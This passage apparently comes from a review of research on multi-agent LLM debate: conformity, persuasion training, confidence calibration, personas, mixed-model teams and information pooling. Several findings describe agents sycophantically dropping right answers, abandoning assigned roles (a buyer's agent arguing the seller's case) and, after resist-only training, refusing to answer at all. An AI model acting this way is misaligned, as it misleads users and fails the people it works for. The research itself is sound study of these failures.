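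Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate how sycophantic each agent was, meaning how far it echoed others without reasoning for itself. The ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned right answers. But the researchers had instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so an agent that dropped a right answer for a peer's wrong one would tend to score high on both measures.

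Accuracy is a clearer test. The table shows results for pairs of agents on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The single-agent figure is for Qwen3-32B, the better of the two models.

| Pair | Single agent | Pair with neutral prompts | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 85.50% | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 85.50% | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

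Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, but these results give that advice little support. The best of the 45 combinations for two Qwen agents beat neutral prompts by only a quarter of a point, and picking the highest of 45 scores on the same questions favours combinations that got lucky. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers did best. In a group of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent, however, one peacemaker and two troublemakers did best. The evidence against pairing two peacemakers is stronger, because that was the worst combination for two Qwen agents and the worst combinations usually included highly agreeable agents. Even the best pairs did worse than Qwen alone.

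The prompts also do not vary stubbornness in isolation. The troublemaker's prompt does not instruct the agent to keep its answer, and the peacemaker's prompt allows the agent to sacrifice accuracy. Some of the harm peacemakers do may come from that permission rather than from their willingness to yield.

Prompting the judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at around 86% to 87% in most of the tests. A likely reason is that a judge cannot please two debaters who disagree, so even a sycophantic judge needs some other way to choose between them.

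### Training agents to resist, to accept, or to do both

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to teach models when to yield. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, turns arguments between two small models into training examples:

1. Two models answer a trivia question separately and then take turns to reply to each other. At each turn, a program generates several alternative replies, using prompts that tell the agent to persuade its partner, accept the partner's view or resist it. Each reply starts a new branch of the dialogue. A branch ends when the agents agree or after four turns.
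2. Each reply earns one point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the replies that follow from it.
3. The program pairs up alternative replies to the same message that give different answers, and marks the one with more points as preferred.
4. Examples of resisting are more common than examples of accepting, so the program discards some of them to balance the two.
5. The model learns to imitate the preferred replies. Further training then makes it more likely to produce the preferred reply in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

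One of the questions is when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley, and the right answer is 1931. Suppose the first agent says 1931 and the second says 1998. If the first agent holds firm, it earns a point. If two of the second agent's possible replies then accept 1931, the total rises to three. If the first agent switches to 1998, it earns nothing and the branch ends. The training example therefore favours holding firm.

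The scoring rule is imperfect because a reply's score depends partly on how long the dialogue continues. An agent that accepts a right answer gets one point and ends the branch, but a wrong agent that refuses can get more if its partner keeps repeating the right answer in later replies.

For comparison, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained one version of each model only on examples of resisting and another only on examples of accepting. They ran three tests. In the first, an adversary argued for a false claim over several rounds. In the second, the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The third was balanced, with half of the cases putting pressure on a right answer and the other half offering a right answer to a model that was wrong. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

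| Training | Adopted the false claim | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Kept a right answer | Adopted a right answer | Balanced test overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2%, 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9%, 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

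The resist-only model did best against misinformation, where refusing to change an answer is always right, and worst on the balanced test. But resist-only training also reduced the model's accuracy to 43.9% before anyone had challenged its answers, and in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all. Its low score on the balanced test therefore overstates how much refusing to change answers hurts performance by itself.

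The trade-off is clearer in the smaller Mistral 7B, although its basic accuracy also fell. Resist-only training raised the share of right answers it kept from 25.3% to 64.7% but cut the share it adopted from 65.6% to 22.4%, so its overall score fell slightly, from 45.4% to 43.6%. Balanced training brought the two shares to 53.0% and 59.2%, and the overall score to 56.1%.

To find out how a balanced model decides when to yield, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues analysed the choices of Llama 3.1 8B. Using only the probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to its partner's, they could predict with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident the messages sounded had no significant effect. The model was apparently comparing both answers with its existing knowledge. This can work because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It is unlikely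 to work when the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, as with the shared misconceptions that Estornell and Liu describe.

The researchers also paired Llama 3.1 70B with the weaker 8B version to answer 1,000 trivia questions. Both models answered alone before the discussion, so whichever went first was also the first to read its partner's answer and reconsider. With two untrained models, accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first, because the weaker one often talked it out of right answers. Balanced training of the stronger model raised the team's average accuracy over both orders from 71.7% to 74.2% and made the order matter much less. Even so, when the trained model went first, its accuracy ended 2.1 points below the stronger model's score without discussion. On these questions, training mainly limited the harm from listening to a weaker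 partner.

### Giving right answers more influence

Choi and colleagues theorize that debate does not improve the average agent because right and wrong answers equally influence the agents who read them. Two training methods from 2026 try to make this influence unequal.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had agents attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, so that others could give more weight to the confident ones. This is of little use if agents are nearly always confident, as GPT-4o was in the experiments of Hao and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two small models with a reward that depends on the stated confidence c, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Apart from scaling, it is

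reward = ln(c) if the answer is right, and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong.

An agent scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, it averages −0.61 by stating 0.7, −0.69 by stating 0.5 and −0.93 by stating 0.95. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training, it did so 75% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 64% to 76%.

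Further training taught the agents to use one another's scores when revising their answers. At first, they learned to ignore their peers and output only a final answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", so an agent's use of these phrases is poor evidence that a peer convinced it.

The count model can show the effect on expected accuracy if each answer an agent reads adds the answer's confidence, instead of one, to the agent's weights. In the earlier group of five agents, each agent starts with weight 3 on the right answer and weight 2 on a wrong one. If right answers carry a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65.5% after one round. If all answers carry the same confidence, it stays at 60%. If the 0.8 and 0.4 are swapped, it falls to 54.3%.

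Zhu and colleagues present a theorem that belief drifts towards the truth whenever right answers carry more confidence on average, but this condition is not quite sufficient. Suppose two agents each start with a weight of 0.5 on each answer. Right answers carry a confidence of 0.05 or 1, equally often, and wrong answers always carry 0.5. Right answers have the higher average, at 0.525, but the expected belief in the right answer falls from 50% to about 48%, because the first units of confidence move a weakly held belief more than later ones do. Belief does drift towards the truth if higher confidence always means a higher chance of being right.

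In the experiments, five copies of a model debated for five rounds. The table shows the average of the published scores on six benchmarks. For the last two rows, a program picked the five starting answers from a set of ten, making them as varied as possible.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
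| Varied answers, debate training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied answers, debate training with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate with trained confidence beat the vote, but the voting agents had received none of the training. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, since both sets of agents learned to debate. Between those rows, confidence added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

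*Learning from Self-Debate* describes a way to train agents to better evaluate what they read. For each training problem, the model writes eight solutions, and a program checks them against the known answer. The method keeps only problems with both right and wrong solutions. The model then reads two of its solutions, usually one for each of its two most common answers, and gives a final answer. It earns rewards for correct answers both in its first attempts and after reading the pair. It cannot succeed by always yielding or always holding firm, because either solution may be right.

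The accompanying theory adds a term to the count model for an agent's own criticism of the answers it has read. In each round, the agent spreads a fixed amount of extra weight over the possible answers. Its critique advantage is the weight it is expected to place on the right answer, minus what it would place there by simply following its current belief. When ordinary debate would leave the expected belief unchanged,

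expected rise in belief = critique advantage / (existing weight + weight added in the round).

Consider again an agent with weights of 3 and 2 that reads five answers. Suppose its criticism adds a weight of 2, and 80% of that is expected to go to the right answer. The right answer is then expected to gain 1.6, compared with 1.2 if the added weight followed the agent's 60% belief, an advantage of 0.4. The expected belief rises by 0.4 / (5 + 7), or 3.3 percentage points. If the advantage stays at 0.4, the next two rounds add 2.1 and 1.5 points. The gains shrink because each round's evidence is a smaller part of the total.

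The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems with five copies of Qwen3-8B. After ordinary training on single solutions, a round of debate lowered average accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6%. After training on pairs, the initial vote scored 56.7% and debate raised it to 61.6%. Training on pairs therefore improved the final score by 8.0 points, of which 2.5 came from better first answers and 5.5 from better use of the debate. Some of the 5.5 points may have come simply from answering a second time.

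### When stubbornness costs accuracy

The scores for Mistral 7B give a rough idea of when stubbornness blocks more corrections than mistakes. If the rates in the balanced test held elsewhere, the resist-only version would beat the untrained one when more than about 52% of challenged agents were right, but it would beat the balanced version only when more than about 76% were right.

When two agents disagree and one is right, half are right, so stubbornness has almost no effect on Mistral's average and selective yielding is clearly better. If four agents in a group of five are right, the higher share (80%) would favour stubbornness. But the group's vote is already correct, so protecting individual answers would not improve it.

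Starting accuracy matters for the same reason. The table shows how a round of debate changed the vote among five agents that had been through the paired training in *Learning from Self-Debate*. It lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Mathematics test | Qwen3-4B: vote before debate | Change after debate | Qwen3-8B: vote before debate | Change after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 87.0% | −1.1 | 88.0% | +0.2 |
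| AMC 2023 | 72.5% | +6.5 | 80.0% | +8.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.7% | +7.3 | 33.3% | +4.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.7% | +1.3 | 25.6% | +6.6 |

Debate produced almost no gain on the easiest test, where there were few wrong answers to correct. Agents that refused to yield would have lost little there, and the smaller model might have done slightly better. On the harder tests, agents that refused would have lost most of the gains from debate. These gains do not always grow with difficulty, perhaps because on very hard problems there is often no agent with the right answer for others to adopt. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so small differences between those rows mean little.

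Zhu and colleagues likewise found that debate tended to help more on harder datasets, where the initial answers varied more. But across individual debates, the correlation between the variety of initial answers and the gain in accuracy was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so disagreement alone does little to predict which debates will help.

Li and colleagues' results in *M3MAD-Bench* suggest that the type of question matters too. On the two medical tests, opposed debate scored 3.8 to 16.0 points below a single agent for all five models. On the mathematics test MATH, three of the models gained 0.6 to 2.0 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 and Qwen2.5 7B lost 34.4. The medical results fit Smit and colleagues' finding that more agreement helped on medical questions. Agents can check the steps of a calculation, but the two weaker models' heavy losses on MATH show that this does not always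 protect a right answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a similar contrast between recall and reasoning. On trivia, discussion could leave a team less accurate than its stronger member. On yes-or-no questions that required several reasoning steps, the team with the trained model averaged about 78% after discussion in either order, while Llama 3.1 70B began at about 73% to 75%. An agent that ignored the discussion would have missed this improvement, though some of it may have come from having more turns to think.

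Stubbornness also cannot repair errors that the agents share. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer but it was not selected as the final one. Stubbornness is meant to keep a correct agent from conforming to a wrong consensus. That failure can explain only some of the remaining 18 debates, because others had degenerated into repetition or badly formatted answers.

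Making agents yield selectively therefore looks more promising than making them all firmer, but it is uncertain how much this would help today. All six studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, mostly small ones, on questions with known answers. The training methods use those answers to determine which changes of mind to reward. For tasks such as judging a policy proposal, which have no answer key, designers would first need another reliable way to tell a correction from a mistake.

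## Experiments with assigned roles, mixed models and preserved disagreement

Designers can keep a group of agents from settling on an answer too soon by making each agent less willing to yield. They can also do so without changing that willingness, by making the agents different from one another or controlling which messages they read. Differences between agents matter for the group's vote when they lead the agents to make different mistakes.

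### Personas that slip during discussion

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 agents could keep national personas while discussing international relations. They took questions from cross-national opinion surveys, gave each of five agents a nationality, and excluded agents whose first answers did not fit their country's survey results. Each agent answered in private, joined a moderated discussion, and then answered in private again. Comparing the private answers with the transcript revealed three kinds of instability:

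- Conformity: during the discussion, an agent voices its teammates' opinion, although it gives a different one in private both before and after.
- Impersonation: an agent speaks as a member of a nationality other than its own.
- Confabulation: an agent's final private opinion matches neither its first one nor anything that anyone proposed in the discussion.

Conformity can change the group's decision without changing any agent's private answer. The agent that opened the discussion often dropped its private opinion before any other agent had spoken, after reading only the other participants' nationalities. This agent also had an outsize influence on the final decision, so the group could end up following its guess about what the others would think.

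Instructions to debate and stand firm made the personas less stable. Agents told to debate impersonated another nationality in 3.12% of messages, compared with 0.26% for agents told to collaborate. Agents confabulated 15.59% of their final opinions after debate and 8.85% after collaboration. Some of the confabulation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, and a control without peers would have shown how much.

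Newer models also lose their roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, mostly about commercial transactions. Depending on the model and the subject, an agent abandoned its role and mirrored its partner in up to 70% of conversations. Advanced reasoning models did so 32.8% of the time. The problem arose after seven or more turns, and fell to 9% when the agents had to give structured responses. An agent that echoes its partner abandons its assigned task as well as its way of speaking, as when a buyer's agent starts to argue the seller's case.

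### Stated disagreement and actual revision

Designers often use tone to preserve disagreement among agents, for example by telling them to be critical. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured how tone affects both what agents say and the positions they hold. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Before each reply, the agent was told to seek common ground (friendly), told to stress-test every position (hostile), or given no instruction about tone. It then replied, rated how far it agreed with its peer's message, and restated its own answer. The table shows the results for committees of two.

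| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly tone | Strong agreement, hostile tone | Leaning towards disagreement, hostile tone | Changed answer in a turn, all tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Models from one family | 81.0% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| Models from different families | 70.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

Tone greatly changed how much the agents said they agreed, and an outside model that read the replies without seeing the ratings mostly confirmed the difference. Mixing model families produced more open disagreement. But agents rarely changed their answers in any committee, and 92.2% to 96.6% of final answers matched the initial ones.

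A heated exchange is weak evidence that agents tested one another's answers, because it may contain no revisions. Nor does a polite exchange show that anyone has given in, since an agent can praise a peer's argument and keep its own answer. Explicit concessions were more informative. When an agent declared strong agreement after a peer had pushed back, it changed its answer every time in committees drawn from one model family or a single model, and 55% of the time in mixed committees. There were only 16 to 20 such turns in each type of committee.

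Answers were stable partly because many agents had nothing to revise. Even without a tone instruction, they strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of the messages they received. Qian therefore ran a further test in which one agent was privately told to oppose whatever its peer had just said. The share of replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but agents changed their answers only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

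Commitment may be another reason. When the prompt contained only the question, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the answer it later held. That rose to 93.0% once the prompt included the model's own stated answer. Deutsch and Gerard's students likewise made fewer errors towards the false majority after writing down their own judgments. But Qian measured the model's probabilities with its reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the 45.9% figure.

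After a peer pushed back, Qwen kept its conclusion but agreed slightly less with its own reasons. Its most likely rating of its earlier statement usually dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". These questions have no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether keeping the conclusion is a strength or a failure to learn.

### Different personas with similar mistakes

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) tested more directly whether personas change an agent's errors, using medical diagnosis. For each of 570 cases, a model invented five specialists, such as a cardiologist and a neurologist for a patient who faints. Every specialist ran on the same model. With Qwen2.5 32B, the correlation between agents' errors was 0.690 when they shared a persona and 0.648 when their personas differed. With a Gemma 4 model, the correlations were 0.667 and 0.644.

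Giving agents different personas made their mistakes only slightly less alike. By the formula for effective voters, five Qwen agents with the same persona are worth 1.33 independent voters, and five with different personas are worth 1.39. For Gemma, the number rises from 1.36 to 1.40.

The panel nevertheless had higher recall (the share of the listed correct diagnoses found) than a single agent on every model except the smallest. The gain was 4 to 12 percentage points, while recall on the smallest model fell by 3.7 points. Even 35 separate attempts by one Qwen agent did not match the panel.

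Much of this advantage may come from how the panel combines its work. Each case has several correct diagnoses, and the program merges the five specialists' lists before the discussion starts. A diagnosis that only one specialist thought of can therefore survive, whereas a majority vote over 35 attempts tends to discard it. A final round also checks for dangerous conditions that the panel may have missed. Recall does not penalise wrong suggestions, so this kind of pooling tends to raise it. On a task with a single answer, five agents with such similar errors would have much less to pool.

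Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three GPT-5.5 agents judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, and gave them different tasks as well as different personas. The sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked that the evidence covered every name, quantity and relation. Correlations between the errors of different roles ranged from about 0.29 to 0.98, and the advocate and the domain expert made especially similar errors. Two agents are worth 1.01 independent voters at a correlation of 0.98 and 1.55 at 0.29, so some differences in task do produce different mistakes.

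Ji then had a program rewrite the role instructions to see whether better wording would fix the remaining errors. The best rewrite changed the sceptic's instructions and raised accuracy on 120 new items by 5.8 points in one run and 5.0 in another, though the first gain was not significant after correction for the seven versions tested. The panel got 49 of the 120 items wrong under every version, probably because all three agents had the same evidence and ran on the same model, so they tended to interpret it in the same way.

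*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports a similar pattern in qualitative coding (labelling passages of text by theme). As the title indicates, personas changed how readily agents reached consensus but improved accuracy little.

### Strong and weak models in one team

Agents with different underlying models usually also differ in ability, so adding variety often means adding a weaker member.

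*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* compared teams on puzzles in which each character is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy who may lie or tell the truth. A regression across 745 results estimated how features of a debate predicted its final accuracy, the share of characters identified correctly. Initial accuracy was the strongest predictor. With the other features held constant, teams that started 10 points higher finished about 6 points higher, and debates that began without a clear majority finished 8.5 points higher than those that began with one. Together, the features explained 39% of the variation in final accuracy.

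This suggests that some initial disagreement helps, but the estimate may be too high. A separate supervisor model, such as GPT-5, broke any ties that remained at the end. Debates with no initial majority were probably more likely to need it, so some of the apparent benefit of disagreement could come from the supervisor. The regression also links larger teams to higher accuracy, but the researchers enlarged teams from three to four by adding the strongest model.

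A team that mixed GPT-5 nano with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini showed what the researchers call a modest but consistent gain over three copies of GPT-5 nano. The gain may not be due to mixing, since either of the two added models may have been better at the puzzles than GPT-5 nano. Teams of weak models did poorly in every debate format.

Weak agents were also much less likely to correct a mistake they shared with the majority. When an agent was part of a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figure was as low as 3.6%. A strong minority therefore has little chance of persuading a wrong majority of weak agents, even with a good argument.

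Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, measured how much weaker members harm a team by combining GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 8B and the still weaker Mistral 7B. Each team answered 100 questions per test, over five runs, and debated for two rounds. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the round 0 vote, then the accuracy of the vote after debate.

| Team | Everyday reasoning | Exam questions | School mathematics |
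|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6%, 74.8% | 81.4%, 82.2% | 94.0%, 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Llama | 74.8%, 74.0% | 82.6%, 81.0% | 93.6%, 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6%, 72.4% | 82.8%, 80.8% | 93.4%, 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2%, 64.4% | 65.0%, 68.0% | 88.4%, 92.8% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Mistral | 62.4%, 59.4% | 65.8%, 58.8% | 90.2%, 87.8% |
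| One of each | 66.6%, 65.4% | 57.8%, 63.4% | 86.8%, 90.2% |

After debate, only one mixed team on one test beat GPT-4o mini working alone, and three copies of GPT-4o mini did about as well on that test. The standard errors are mostly between one and three points, so the small differences could be chance. The losses of 10 points or more in teams made up mostly of weaker models are much too large to be chance.

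A single weak agent did almost no damage to the round 0 vote, because two strong agents that agree can outvote it. But with one Mistral agent present, debate reduced accuracy on all three tests, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Across the experiments, agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Promising them a notional payoff for each correct answer did not fix this, and in many cases made these switches to wrong answers more frequent.

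Debate did help some teams in which GPT-4o mini was outnumbered. On exam questions, the team with one of each model gained 5.6 points, presumably because the weaker agents adopted some of GPT-4o mini's answers. But the team still scored 19.2 points below GPT-4o mini alone, so debate recovered only some of the points lost by giving weak and strong models equal votes.

A simple calculation shows how good weaker members must be before their votes are worth counting. Suppose a strong agent is right with probability p on questions with two options, and two weaker agents are each right with probability q. If all three make mistakes independently, a majority vote beats the strong agent only when

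[q / (1 − q)]² > p / (1 − p).

A strong agent with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. For a majority vote with two weaker agents to beat it, each weaker agent needs odds above 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy, if the agents make mistakes independently. If the weaker agents are right 80% of the time, the vote is right 92.8% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to 86.8%, below that of the strong agent alone. Two copies of the same weak model need to be more accurate still, since their mistakes coincide more often.

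When two strong agents and one weaker agent vote, the weaker agent affects the result only if the strong ones disagree. Including it is better than adding a third strong copy if it is right more often on those disputed questions, which is possible even if it is much worse overall. In the experiments of Wynn and colleagues, groups with the weaker agent and groups with a third strong copy performed about equally well in the round 0 vote.

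### Passing on the messages that differ most

A program can also preserve disagreement by choosing which messages agents read. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, built a method of this kind called Diversity-Aware Retention. After each round, it works as follows:

1. A program finds the majority answer and gives every response an uncertainty score, based on how improbable the model found the words of its own answer.
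2. A separate call to a language model reads all the responses and lists those that differ most from one another and from the majority answer.
3. The program passes on the listed responses word for word, along with their uncertainty scores and the majority answer. If the list is empty, it passes on everything.

Suppose two agents answer A and one answers B. In ordinary debate, each agent sees all three responses, so A appears twice as often as B. With the filter, each A agent sees only its own response and the B response, while the B agent still sees all three. Across the three agents, A appears four times and B three times, so B's share of the answers shown rises from 33% to 43%.

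This method does not make any agent more stubborn, but like Estornell and Liu's remedy, it makes dissenters more prominent even when they are wrong. The table shows average accuracy on six tests with four agents.

| Model | Ordinary debate | Vote without debate | Debate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
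| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The filtered debates beat the vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points. These figures are slightly biased towards debate because Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of two rounds, and a designer could not reliably pick that round without knowing the answers.

Disagreement was probably not the main source of the improvement over ordinary debate. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that kept the most similar responses. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3%, keeping similar responses 73.0% and keeping different ones 79.7%. Keeping similar responses thus achieved 80% of the gain from keeping different ones, and between 39% and 78% in the other three combinations of model and test. Shorter prompts, or the added scores and majority answer, may explain much of the gain that did not come from disagreement. The filter also removed few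 responses in some cases. With four Qwen2.5 1.5B agents on arithmetic, it kept an average of 3.7 of the four responses.

Choosing responses by their content still seems better than choosing by answer alone. When a fixed rule dropped every response that repeated an answer, the 3B model's arithmetic score was 75.5%. If two agents reach the same answer by different routes, such a rule discards one of the routes.

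### Voting in place of required consensus

Another way to preserve disagreement is to let the agents vote instead of requiring consensus. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required agreement from more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents. Three agents with expert personas took turns speaking. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when enough of them did. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds, wrote separate final answers and voted on them.

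The table compares each type of rule with a single agent that reasoned step by step. The voting averages exclude approval voting, in which agents could support any number of answers. Agents tended to approve nearly everything, and on one test 59% of the approval-voting debates ended without a decision.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: single agent | Voting | Consensus | Llama 3 70B: single agent | Voting | Consensus |
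|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.1% | 51.7% | 54.0% | 75.5% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2% | 31.1% | 36.0% | 60.8% | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9% | 29.7% | 31.0% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8% | 56.7% | 43.6% | 68.0% | 69.9% | 56.4% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
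| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5% | 54.8% | 28.4% | 66.8% | 59.6% | 60.9% |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from the smaller model that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by an average of 13.2 points, and that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8. The larger model's results support this conclusion much less. Voting's large lead on the murder mysteries disappeared, because it had come from the smaller model's failure to follow the prompt used for the consensus rules and the single agent. On reading comprehension, voting kept a lead of 13.5 points, but consensus did better on the questions that the passage could not answer. On the other tests, the two types of rule differed by less than three points. A single agent beat both types on four of the six tests.

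The agents agreed quickly, reaching consensus in an average of 1.42 rounds. On MMLU, 59.5% of debates ended in the first round even under the rule requiring unanimity. The agents had not answered separately beforehand, so this early consensus often meant that two of them had accepted the first speaker's draft.

Two changes to the procedure were meant to prevent this. In the first, All-Agents Drafting, every agent wrote its own answer before reading the others'. The paper reports an average gain of 3.3 points on StrategyQA, though the two averages it gives, 58.3% and 62.8%, are 4.5 points apart. In the second, Collective Improvement, agents did not converse. They saw only one another's solutions from the previous round and then revised their own. Average accuracy rose by 7.4 points, to 65.7%.

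Although Kaesberg and colleagues describe Collective Improvement as restricted communication, it is close to the original debate procedure of Du and colleagues, which has no turn-taking. The gain therefore shows mainly that taking turns is harmful when the first speaker's draft becomes everyone's starting point. The comparison had no group that voted without discussion, so it is not evidence that discussion beats a plain vote. Restricting what agents see can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 83.6% to 78.8% on one test when Ji hid the earlier rounds from the agents.

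Kaesberg and colleagues also told agents to take a critical tone. The final answers then differed in meaning about as much as they did under Collective Improvement (average similarity of 0.843 versus 0.845, where 1 means identical), but accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Variety seems to help more when it comes from agents working separately than when it comes from telling them to object.

Agents reviewing a group's final answer on StrategyQA challenged it 60% less often if they could see the debate that had produced it. This did little harm here, because the replacement answers were no better on average and sometimes worse.

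### Which differences change the answer

Of the five kinds of role diversity, only voice is mostly a matter of presentation. Persona and tone instructions change how agents write and how readily they say they agree, but have little effect on which questions they get wrong.

An assigned task can have an effect if it changes what an agent looks for. In Ji's panel, verdicts leaned towards "unsupported" when the sceptic spoke first and towards "supported" when the advocate did. On one set of scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on speaking order. This kind of role mainly moves the threshold for accepting a claim. A designer therefore has to know which way a panel errs before adding a sceptic, who improves a panel that accepts too much but harms one that already rejects too much.

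Differences in position are useful when agents reach them separately. The logic puzzles and the drafting experiment both suggest this, while Qian's forced opposition changed few answers. An agent that reaches a different answer through its own work may have found something the others missed, whereas one told to disagree has to invent an objection even if there is no good one.

Using a different underlying model can make agents' errors more independent than any persona can, but only if that model is nearly as capable as the others on the task. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a much weaker model did not measurably improve accuracy as a single voter. It usually lowered accuracy when it joined the discussion, and did the most harm when most of the agents used it. A designer who wants variety from such a model would do better to collect its answer separately than to include it in a discussion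 with stronger agents.

None of these experiments deliberately gave agents different information, which Qian suggests is why so few agents changed their answers. In one of the rare cases where an agent did, its peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent's own reasoning had left out. Agents with the same prompt and similar training seldom have a new consideration to offer one another.

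## Experiments in which agents hold different information or skill

When agents start with different facts, the group may be unable to find the right answer unless the agents share what they know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one.

### How shared facts can pick the wrong candidate

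Suppose three agents must hire either Anna or Ben. Anna has seven strengths and Ben has four, all equally important, so Anna is the better choice. All three agents know Ben's four strengths and one of Anna's. Each agent also knows two more of Anna's strengths that the other agents don't know.

| Facts considered | Strengths of Anna | Strengths of Ben | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What any one agent knows | 3 | 4 | Ben |
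| What all three agents share | 1 | 4 | Ben |
| Everything the group knows | 7 | 4 | Anna |

Each agent reasons correctly from its own facts and prefers Ben, so the round 0 vote is unanimous and wrong. No agent has the right answer for the others to adopt, and the group can find it only by exchanging facts.

The numbers in this example come from Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, which also explains why discussion often fails to bring out the missing facts. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. A fact that all three know then has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the discussion will include 2.6 of Ben's strengths and 2.5 of Anna's, although Anna has nearly twice as many. Ben's lead grows if agents also prefer to mention facts that support their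 current choice.

Exchanging confidence levels cannot replace exchanging facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match, whichever type it saw. Sharing these estimates therefore tells the agents nothing new, but they can settle the question by telling each other the connector types. On 60 tasks that involved matching orders to products, a formula that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 right, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60 right.

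### Dissent in human groups

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. The best candidate was chosen by 83% of groups when every member had all the facts, but by only 18% when the facts were divided among the members, even though the instructions warned participants that others might have different information. In one condition, the share of individuals who preferred the most popular wrong candidate rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it.

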